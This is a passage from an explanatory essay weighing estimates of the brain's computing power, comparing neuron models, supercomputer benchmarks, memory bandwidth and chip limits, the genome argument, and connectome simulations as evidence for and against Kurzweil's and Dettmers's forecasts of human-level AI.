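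ELM also counters a point that Dettmers made in defence of convolution. He accepted that programs can reproduce the activity of neurons with little computation by calculating each moment from the one before, but he objected that such programs generally cannot learn and so cannot form memories. ELM calculates each moment in this way, and Spieler and colleagues set its parameters by training.

They also tested a classic model that treats a neuron as an adder, which sums its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The score in the table is the chance that a model gives a higher rating to a moment when the neuron fired than to a moment when it did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

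| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adder with a leak | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM with branches, smallest successful version | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The adder's score of 0.912 is worse than it looks, because the neuron is silent in nearly every millisecond. At that score, the adder would rate about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds above a typical spike, whereas ELM would do so for about 9. The objection is therefore right that adding up the inputs does not capture what this neuron does. But correcting this took only about four times as many parameters.

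If every parameter in the 8,104-parameter version takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating one neuron takes about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and simulating all 86 billion in the brain takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is over a thousand times less than for the seven-layer network, but still more than a hundred times Kurzweil's 10^16. The estimate is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical one. More than half of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which have about four dendrites and fifteen inputs each. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

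A serious reservation about these figures is that both teams imitated a simulated neuron. Nobody can yet record or control all the synapses of a living neuron at once, so nobody knows how closely the simulation resembles a real one. A living neuron might be harder to imitate. It also changes as it learns, unlike the simulated one. Spieler and colleagues also gave the branch version information about which inputs were neighbours, and it did worse when they scrambled the order. On the other hand, predicting every spike to the millisecond may be more than a brain needs, because in many parts of the brain the average rate of firing may carry the information.

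The experiments also don't show that one neuron can do what a deep network can. Dettmers claims that a single neuron can produce the same outputs as the convolutional networks of his day. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed a direct test, which was to teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Carlsmith would consider success very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons, but the computer scientist Paul Christiano told him he was very sceptical it would work. Spieler and colleagues trained ELM to add two spoken digits, but the versions that succeeded had at least 67,000 parameters, many more than imitating the neuron required. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

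### The cost of copying and the cost of matching

The objection combines three claims: neurons are complex, simulating them takes a great deal of computing, and matching what they achieve takes just as much. The first is well supported. The evidence for the second is mixed, since simulations have needed much less than 10^21 FLOP/s for some purposes. Only the third matters for Kurzweil's forecast, and it does not follow from the other two.

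A computer chip is a good example, because its complexity is fully known. The MOS 6502 was a processor in early home computers, with about 3,500 transistors and a typical speed of a million cycles per second. A simulator that updates each transistor once per cycle performs

3,500 × 1,000,000 = 3.5 × 10^9 updates per second.

The chip completes fewer than a million instructions per second. A program that carries out the same instructions without simulating transistors might need 20 operations for each one, or at most 2 × 10^7 per second, which is 175 times fewer than the transistor simulation needs. If the chip is adding up a shop's takings from 1,000 sales, any computer can get the answer with 1,000 additions. Transistors are complicated, and simulating the electrons in each one would take vastly more operations, but adding up the sales would still take the same amount of arithmetic.

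A computer can sometimes do what a neuron does without simulating its structure. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Complex electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. Simulating those processes would take a lot of computation, whereas a computer can do the mathematics directly in a few steps.

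About 30 neurons in the crab's stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm, so a program need not copy any one combination. It might generate the rhythm without simulating neurons. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models fail to do. A program that reproduced only the basic rhythm would therefore leave out part of what the circuit does.

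The difference between copying the brain and matching its performance is largest for proteins and genes. Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain, estimated that simulating all its molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. But a molecule affects thinking only if it changes the signals that a cell sends to other cells, and many of these changes are slow. Chemical signalling inside a neuron often takes seconds, and biologists call a gene's response rapid if it happens within minutes. Carlsmith cites one estimate that a neuron's chemistry performs about a million computations per second, or roughly 9 × 10^16 per second for the whole brain. Markram's figure is several trillion times higher.

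A slow process can still require a lot of computation, because a neuron may need to track fast events to decide on a slow change. For instance, some synapses become stronger or weaker depending on whether spikes arrive a few milliseconds earlier or later. But for biochemistry to bring the total back to 10^21, each neuron's chemistry would have to contribute more than 10 billion useful operations per second, and Dettmers gives no evidence of anything close to that. Carlsmith concludes that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match what the brain can do.

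Engineers design computer chips so that the list of instructions fully describes what a chip does, and programmers can safely ignore everything underneath. Nobody designed the brain this way, so there may be no level at which the details stop mattering, and if there is one, it may be hard to find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording could observe and alter every part of a simulated 6502 chip, but the standard methods of neuroscience did not enable them to work out how it processed information.

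### Whether evolution has left anything to simplify

Dettmers anticipated the reply that programmers will find methods that need less computation than the brain's, and called it "rather arrogant". The brain uses so much energy that each species has about as many neurons as its diet can support. In his view, humans could support theirs only because cooking made food easier to digest. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to remove waste from an organ that needs so much energy. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron with different jobs, and distantly related species still share many of the same circuits. He takes this as evidence that the circuits are already close to the best possible and that their complexity serves a purpose.

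This is a good argument against assuming that most of the brain's activity is useless. It is weaker as an argument about FLOP/s, because evolution favoured efficiency in other things. A neuron has to grow in an embryo, repair itself and run on sugar, and much of its machinery serves these purposes. Brains and computers also differ in which operations they do easily. A cell membrane adds up thousands of electrical currents automatically, while a computer has to perform each addition. But a computer can multiply two numbers in one step, while the locust needs a specialised neuron to do it. Even if the brain were the best possible device made of cells, copying its operations could be an inefficient way to program a computer.

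The argument is strongest for abilities that have long mattered for survival, such as seeing and moving. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that matched people at everything would have to do nearly as much useful computation as the brain. This would rule out substitutes that need far less computation, but it would not show that the figure is 10^21, because the amount of useful computation in the brain is itself disputed.

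Evolutionary history also gives some reason to think that individual neurons are fairly simple. Two of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted argued that the earliest neurons probably did basic jobs, such as making an animal respond to touch. Evolution tends to reuse existing parts, and human neurons do not look very different from those of much simpler animals. On this view, people are more intelligent than those animals mainly because they have more neurons with better connections. Another expert, Erik De Schutter, disagreed, saying that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying, and that there are good reasons for the complexity. But a process that adds without simplifying could also leave neurons with many features that an engineer could omit.

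Dettmers also objects that the hope of finding better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since no number of failures would disprove it. This criticism is fair when the hope is vague, but a claim about a particular task can be tested by writing a program and measuring how much computing it uses. His own position is at least as hard to test, since proving it would require showing that every program that uses less computing must fail.

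Some of his examples have already been tested this way. In 2015 he wrote that a person can look at an unfamiliar plant and judge how much water and sunlight it needs, and that AI would not be able to do this "for quite some time". Today's AI models can answer such questions from a photograph. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion FLOP for each word or part of a word it produces, so producing 50 of these per second takes 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundred-millionth of 10^21. Such a model cannot prune the plants, and judging them is a small part of what people do with their eyes, but he offered this task as an example of what the brain's extra computation is for.

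The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machine intelligence may be simpler than the biological kind, just as an aeroplane's flight, which engineers can describe in terms of air moving around a wing, is simpler than a bird's. Dettmers sees some truth in this comparison and agrees that AI need not copy every detail of the brain, but he asks, "Where do we draw the line?" His estimate includes dendrites and leaves out proteins, partly because proteins are too complex and partly because nobody has the data to model them. Those are practical reasons for leaving proteins out of an estimate, and they do not show that a machine would need to reproduce dendrites but not proteins.

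## Memory and data movement, which operations per second do not measure

A computer's FLOP/s rating is the speed at which it can do arithmetic on numbers that have already reached its processor. Fetching those numbers from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so two machines with the same rating can differ greatly in how much useful work they do. Even with an exact FLOP/s figure for the brain, we would not know how much memory a machine needs to match it, or how fast the machine has to move data.

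### Why machines with equal FLOP/s can differ

Suppose two computers can each perform 10^15 FLOP/s and run the same language model, which has 100 billion parameters of one byte each. Producing each word takes about 200 billion FLOP, so either computer could produce 5,000 words per second if arithmetic were the only limit. But the processor also has to read all 100 billion bytes from memory for every word. The speed at which it reads them is called the memory bandwidth. If one computer reads a trillion bytes per second, it produces ten words per second and uses 0.2 percent of its arithmetic capacity. If the other reads ten trillion, it produces a hundred words per second and uses 2 percent.

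Companies that run such models work around the problem by serving many people at once. The processor reads each parameter once and uses it in hundreds of conversations, which keeps the arithmetic units busy but doesn't make any single conversation faster. Kurzweil's $1,000 brain would run one mind, so it would gain little speed this way.

Memory size also matters, because a computer has to fetch parameters from a disk if the model does not fit in memory. At five billion bytes per second, each word would take twenty seconds. Splitting the model between several chips solves this, but the chips then have to pass intermediate results to one another over links slower than their own memory, so beyond some point extra chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

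### Storage and processing in the brain

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it to each signal it receives, so the brain does not have to fetch that value from a separate memory. Most computers store data in one place and process it in another. The delay from moving data between the two is called the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described this design in 1945.

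The RTX 5080 graphics card can perform 900 trillion 4-bit operations per second, enough to match nine brains if each brain needs 10^14. But storing 100 trillion connection strengths at 4 bits each would require 50 trillion bytes of memory, and the card has 16 billion, so more than 3,000 cards would be needed. If each connection carried one signal per second, the machine would also have to read 50 trillion bytes per second, about fifty times what one card can read.

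This comparison assumes that a machine needs one stored number for every synapse. It may need far fewer, just as it may need fewer operations than a detailed simulation of neurons. Language models can already do many tasks with a hundredth or a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Communication also takes time and energy in the brain, because signals travel along axons from one neuron to another.

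### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) compared brains with computers by how fast they move information, using a benchmark that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer builds a large graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches it by following edges from point to point. The search takes very little arithmetic, but the next point could be anywhere in memory, so the score depends mainly on how quickly the machine can move data.

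Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but a brain is already a graph, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. Grace counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. The brain was therefore between about one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

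Grace's figure for the brain comes from almost the same multiplication Kurzweil did in 1999, but with a realistic firing rate. Her larger change was to measure the computer in TEPS. Sequoia could perform about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, more than the 10^16 Kurzweil thought a brain needed, but in TEPS it probably fell short of one brain. It could do about 700 arithmetic operations in the time it took to follow one edge.

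Grace estimated that hardware matching the brain's TEPS would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour in 2015. She guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it to $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. At that price, a machine could compete with well-paid people if hardware were all it needed. Based on Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, hardware would reach the same price around 2019 or had already done so.

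TEPS avoids the dispute over how much computing a dendrite does, since it counts only the signals between neurons. But if dendrites do a lot of computing, TEPS leaves it out. The benchmark may also understate how well computers run AI programs, because an AI program usually reads its parameters in a predictable order, which is much faster than the scattered memory access needed to search a graph.

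Carlsmith discusses a related approach, the communication method, which uses the brain's capacity to move information as evidence of how much it computes. For example, if the brain had Sequoia's ratio of arithmetic to communication, Grace's range would correspond to 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But we have little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio, because engineers give supercomputers so much arithmetic partly because it is cheap.

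### Dettmers's dates for a brain-scale supercomputer

Data movement was also central to the hardware forecast in Dettmers's 2015 post. The usual ranking of supercomputers uses LINPACK, a benchmark in which machines solve equations using large tables of numbers with few zeros. A processor can use each number many times after fetching it, so slow memory has little effect on the score. Dettmers preferred the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, or HPCG, whose tables are mostly zeros. The processor does very little with each number before it has to fetch more. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, scored 33.9 petaflop/s on LINPACK (one petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) but only 0.58 on HPCG.

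He then worked out how many times the HPCG score would have to double to reach his figure for the brain, about 10^21:

1.075 × 10^21 ÷ (0.58 × 10^15) ≈ 1.9 million
log₂(1.9 million) ≈ 21

Doubling every year gives 2037. Doubling every 1.8 years, which he took to be the average over the previous sixty years, gives 2053, and doubling every three years gives 2078. He thought 2078 might be quite accurate, because the bandwidth of the links between computers was doubling about every three years and he expected those links to become the main constraint. Computers training one neural network together must keep exchanging updates to its connection strengths, so if the links are slow, adding computers can slow the training. He also mentioned electricity, the rising cost of chip factories, and transistors that would be only a few atoms wide by about 2025. He ended by suggesting that even a date beyond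 2100 might be close to correct.

Dettmers held computers to a stricter standard than brains. For the computer, he counted only the operations it achieved on a task that leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. His figure for the brain leaves out many processes, but it counts every operation in his model of a neuron at full speed, with no reduction for any time neurons spend waiting for signals.

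### How supercomputers and AI clusters have grown since

The HPCG trend has turned out much as Dettmers expected. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the June ranking in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with 22 petaflop/s. That is 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or one doubling every 2.1 years since Dettmers's post.

| Doubling time | HPCG score expected by mid-2026, petaflop/s | Year it reaches 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
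| 1 year | 1,200 | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | 40 | 2053 |
| 2.1 years (actual) | 22 | 2059 |
| 3 years | 7 | 2078 |

He was also right that arithmetic would improve faster than data movement. LineShine scores 2,198 petaflop/s on LINPACK, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is 65 times Tianhe-2's score, but LineShine's HPCG score is only 1 percent of its LINPACK score, compared with 1.7 percent for Tianhe-2.

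The computers that train AI have grown far faster. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. His wording could also mean 100,000 racks of 72 chips, but The Next Web considers that very unlikely. By Nvidia's specifications, each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of the maximum, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), published by a company that sells AI computing. On those figures the cluster performs

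100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.2 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s

This is about a twentieth of Dettmers's figure for the brain, and about forty times what his fastest trend implied for 2026. Nvidia's chief executive also said that 400,000 more chips would come online next. If they are equally fast and OpenAI adds them to the same cluster, the cluster will reach about a quarter of 10^21.

The growth of AI clusters is the better guide to AI, although the two trends measure slightly different things. HPCG uses 64-bit numbers, and AI clusters have grown mostly because companies bought more chips. Deep learning runs more efficiently than HPCG, although Dettmers expected it to run even less efficiently, because training consists mostly of multiplying matrices with few zeros, as in LINPACK, and the processor can use each parameter for many examples after fetching it once.

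Some evidence suggests that very large machines are hard to use well. According to *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, and the resulting model wasn't very good. Lockwood was helping to train a large model at Microsoft at the time, so he saw the difficulties firsthand. But he wrote this in May 2026, about four months before OpenAI released Astra.

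Choosing HPCG over LINPACK explains only a small part of the gap between Dettmers's dates and Kurzweil's. A supercomputer first passed Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second on LINPACK in 2011, and Japan's Fugaku was the first to pass it on HPCG, nine years later in 2020. Raising the requirement from 10^16 to Dettmers's 10^21 adds about 35 years at the actual HPCG growth rate, so his late dates come mainly from his higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

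### The argument that chips are near their limits

In December 2025, Dettmers returned to the subject in an essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that hardware will soon stop improving, however much computing human-level AI might require. This time he did not use an estimate of the brain's computing power.

The essay starts from the principle that computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to where it does the arithmetic, and the resources this takes rise steeply with distance. Chips therefore keep a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and larger ones further away. The larger memories use the same technology but are slower, because the data has further to travel. Shrinking transistors reduces the resources needed for arithmetic much faster than those needed for memory, and memory now takes up nearly all the area of a chip. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily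 build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough for the speed to be useful.

He claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory stacked close to the processor, circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements in how chips work together within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

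Dettmers combines this with the claim that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, AI companies could make steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost has to grow exponentially, so he expected scaling to last only one or perhaps two more years. He thinks a superintelligent machine would face the same physical limits and could not overcome them through better design.

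### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run faster at Together AI, replied with a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's summary accepts that the constraints are real but argues that AI is far from reaching them. Besides the 20 percent figure for training, the summary reports that models use less than 10 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity when answering questions. Fu expects better software and 4-bit training to make use of much of the remaining capacity. He also points out that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so their performance was weak evidence of what the latest hardware could do. Together AI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the computing that Fu wants to make more efficient.

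Fu's figures imply a limit to the gains from better software. Raising utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent would make training five times faster, equal to about three years of progress at the rate Kurzweil now reports. No real program reaches 100 percent. The low figure for answering questions is also partly unavoidable. *Model FLOPs utilization*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that memory usually limits how fast models produce text. Better software can help a processor make full use of its memory but can't make the memory faster.

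Still, SemiAnalysis reports that software changes alone raised the output of an AMD chip running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 110 times its initial level in 26 days. The software was probably very inefficient at the start, so gains of this size are unlikely to recur for the same model and chip.

Dettmers's claim that GPUs stopped improving in 2018 looks too strong. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, Nvidia's B300 chip delivers twelve times as much performance per dollar as the H100, which is four years older. The B300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones, and SemiAnalysis warns that this is not a controlled test of the chips alone. If the switch to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, a sixfold gain remains, or a doubling about every nineteen months. Dettmers could reply that much of this gain came from features that engineers can't add again. The slow recent progress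 of $1,000 graphics cards fits his claim much better.

Both men have a good case on number formats. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 4-bit training that comes close to the accuracy of 16-bit training, as Fu hoped. Nvidia's research lab published it, so independent tests would be more convincing. But the numbers cannot get much shorter, because another fourfold cut like the one from 16 bits to 4 would leave a single bit.

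Memory bandwidth has improved more than Dettmers expected in 2015, when he described it as almost static. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* put the gain at two to three times with each generation of GPUs. However, latency, the delay before requested data arrives, has not improved. A company serving thousands of people can hide this delay by working on other requests while it waits. A single mind cannot do this if each of its steps depends on the one before, so latency is a more serious obstacle to Kurzweil's thinking machines, which he expects to run at least a million times faster than brains.

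The two men's predictions about models are harder to compare. Astra is the kind of model Fu was waiting for, since it was trained on recent chips in a very large cluster. The Next Web reports that it scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and 99.9 percent with supporting software from OpenAI. Software made the difference between those scores, as Fu would expect, but neither score separates the effect of a larger cluster from that of better training methods. Dettmers's deadline for the end of scaling is also not until late 2027.

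They also disagree less about what AI can already do than their titles suggest. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could now help with work as difficult as writing software that runs on GPUs, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. Dettmers has written that agents should produce more than 90 percent of all code and text. He still denies that AGI will happen because he thinks AGI must also be able to do physical work, and that the data needed to train robots is too expensive to collect.

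## Whether the brain's design must be understood or copied first

Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that matching the brain's computing power was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, which would also need the right software. He expected engineers to get most of the software by reverse-engineering the brain, working out how each region does its job and writing programs that do the same. In 2013 he told O'Keefe that people would be able to build a functioning artificial brain by 2029, because software was improving exponentially along with hardware.

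In 2005 Kurzweil supported this by noting that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year and that researchers were quickly turning the results into working models. Kurzweil (2007) added in a lecture that brain research was already improving AI. He said his speech-recognition software had become much better after his team copied the early stages of the auditory cortex, and that Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision at MIT, had told him of a similar improvement in programs based on the visual cortex.

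### The genome argument

Some critics thought a program equivalent to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. Kurzweil answered that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the calculation from a press report of August 2010. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's three billion positions carries two bits:

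3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 800 million bytes
without the repetition: about 50 million bytes
half of that for the brain: 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

The compression is the least reliable step. Kurzweil's example is a sequence called Alu, which by his count occurs 300,000 times but which a compressed file would need to store only once. However, the copies have mutated separately for millions of years, and a lossless file has to record all their differences. Programs designed to compress DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. Kurzweil's own estimate of the useful part of the genome has also varied, from 23 million bytes in his Edge reply to Lanier to a range of 30 to 100 million in 2005.

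A better way to reach a similar number is to count only the DNA that natural selection has preserved, which geneticists put at roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 75 million bytes. The argument holds even without much compression. Half of the whole genome, uncompressed, comes to about 15 million lines of code at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, and large software companies already maintain programs of that size.

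Kurzweil estimates that an adult brain holds about a billion times as much information as its design. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, a figure generated by a very short formula that shows new detail however far one zooms in. His main biological example is the cerebellum. In his account, the genome describes one module with four types of neuron, and development repeats it ten billion times with random variations. The design takes only tens of thousands of bytes. The connections acquire useful information later, as a child learns to walk, talk and catch a ball.

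### The seed and what grows from it

Myers objected that the genome contains protein sequences and rules about when cells should make those proteins, not the brain's design. The brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another in a growing embryo. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB's effect in a cell depends on several other proteins and on the supply of nutrients. Biologists learned this by experiment because they could not work it out from the sequence. Myers concluded that anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development to get a brain.

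Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed starting from the genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also said the press had misreported his date, and that he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one.

Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it if growth keeps adding information. The length of an operating system can't be worked out by counting the processor's transistors, and a perfect copy of the processor would not include any games. He accepted that the cortex has many similar parts. But each of its pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell there, has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not list.

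In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella mostly agreed with Myers but thought he was too harsh. Novella objected that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs input from the eyes to organise itself, the regions that control movement need practice against gravity, and the language regions need to hear language. Describing one module and adding "repeat a billion times" would not describe the cortex either, since each copy connects to the rest of the brain in its own way. The primary visual cortex comes closest to simple repetition, because its neurons form a grid that matches the field of view. Novella said this is partly why scientists understand it better than the regions used for planning and abstract thought.

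A weaker form of Kurzweil's argument still holds. A fertilised egg grows into a brain, and any information the genome lacks has to come from the egg, the laws of physics and experience. The laws of physics can be written down briefly, although calculating their effects in an embryo would take an enormous amount of computing. So it is reasonable to think that a brain-like learning system has a fairly compact description.

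But a short program can be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at ours. We can't tell from the size of the design when people will discover it. Myers similarly complained that Kurzweil never measured how much scientists already know about the brain or how much they still need to learn. He wrote that a penny in a savings account also grows exponentially, but it will not be a million dollars in twenty years.

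Myers's comparison with a processor also helps Kurzweil more than Myers intended. A processor needs programmers to write its games, whereas a child's brain gets most of its knowledge from experience. If a machine could learn the same way, engineers would have to design only the learner, and the genome argument is that this design is small.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known case against Kurzweil's software forecast in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

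They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress in understanding the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Neuroscientists may therefore have to study each circuit separately, while engineers can understand every transistor by studying one.

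In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book. His main answer repeated the genome argument. If every circuit in the brain were unique, he wrote, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome has less than a billion. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs.

This rules out a literal reading of what Allen and Greaves wrote, but a genome can specify thousands of different designs. The fruit fly, whose genome is much smaller than ours, has about 139,000 neurons in its brain, which researchers have sorted into more than 8,000 types. Many types in the visual areas recur hundreds of times, while many elsewhere have only one neuron on each side of the brain. The human neocortex may be more repetitive, as Kurzweil believes, but the fly shows that even a small genome can produce a brain with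 thousands of types of neuron for scientists to understand.

Novella had described something like the brake a year earlier. Reading the last tenth of the human genome was no harder than reading the first tenth, so faster machines sped up the whole project. Understanding the brain may not work like that, because each gain can make the next one harder. His example was speech recognition, which had improved less than Kurzweil predicted. Within a few years, however, speech recognition became much more accurate, mainly because engineers took a different approach and trained larger neural networks on more recordings, without any comparable advance in the science of hearing.

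AI Impacts criticises Allen for much the same fault that Myers found in Kurzweil. Allen measured neither the speed of progress nor the distance to the goal, so slow progress alone does not imply that people will miss it by 2045. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objects instead that people could use a scanner to copy and run a brain that nobody understood. Allen and Greaves thought this would fail because a model must also include how each part behaves, which a scan does not show. Neuroscientists have since mapped enough brains to test this disagreement.

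### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The table shows the progress so far, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map |
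|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007 percent of the brain |

The worm's map dates from 1986 and took fifteen years to make. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones, which pass current directly from cell to cell. If Cannon were right that copying needs no understanding, the worm should have been easy to simulate long ago. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes a sensible standard for success. The simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real one would, and its behavior should not drift further from a real worm's over time.

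No simulation has met this standard. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines the wiring diagram with models of neurons, muscles and the body. It can reproduce basic crawling, but in its current form signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons don't respond to what the body touches. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds feedback from the body to the neurons and reproduces some simple sensing and the worm's zigzag path. Real worms also remember which smells came with food, search systematically for food when it runs out, and sleep.

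The main obstacle is that the diagram doesn't show how the neurons behave. Scientists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a cell's voltage, and OpenWorm fills the gaps with values from other animals. Most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals instead of spikes. The diagram also omits some of the communication between neurons. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that could not be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release small proteins that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

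Simeon and colleagues avoided these problems by ignoring the wiring. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best ones predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks did not predict how the worms would move, and their longer forecasts were poor. But training them required many recordings and no theory of what any neuron does.

### What the fly's connectome could predict

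Copying has produced its best results with the fruit fly. FlyWire, an international consortium, finished a map of an adult female's brain in 2023, and other researchers soon used it to simulate the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, and the total leaks away over time. This kind of model does badly at imitating a single large neuron from the cortex.

Even so, the simulation worked well for some behaviours. Simulating the taste of sugar activated neurons that help the fly extend its proboscis to feed. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing these neurons in living flies stopped the behaviour. Similar models have predicted circuits that flies use for grooming. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that a program can leave out most of a neuron's detail and still capture what a circuit does. However, the path from tasting sugar to extending the proboscis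 is short, and most of the published predictions concern simple functions that biologists already understood.

A group led by Srinivas Turaga at the Janelia Research Campus combined copying with training. They built 50 models of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, copied the connections from a connectome, and trained the models to detect motion in short films. The simulated neurons' activity matched nearly all the findings of 26 earlier studies of living flies. The models also identified the cells already known to detect motion in flies. The connectome showed which neurons connect, and training supplied much of what it left out, such as how strongly the neurons influence one another.

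The models are less accurate for individual cells. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and found that predictions from wiring often failed. Larger neurons did not respond to a larger part of the visual field in these flies, although many models were built on that assumption. Cells with similar connections did not always respond similarly. Clandinin concludes that models based on a connectome give a sketch of what a brain area does but become unreliable at finer detail.

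Future maps could add some of the missing information, including the fly's electrical synapses, which Marder thinks will change a good deal of what researchers believe about its circuits. Learning is harder to add. The neuroscientist Adriane Otopalik told The Transmitter that the way connections change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain", but a connectome cannot show these changes because it records one animal at one moment, and the imaging destroys the brain.

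### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In April 2025 a large American project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 per neuron. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

One part of the project examined 1,188 excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, and 164 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. Different types of inhibitory cell tended to connect to different types of excitatory cell. This counts against Kurzweil's 2005 claim that the details of cortical wiring are mostly random. But it suggests that wiring follows rules about cell types, and those rules would take far less space to list than 523 million synapses. Kurzweil could reasonably cite this as support for the genome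 argument.

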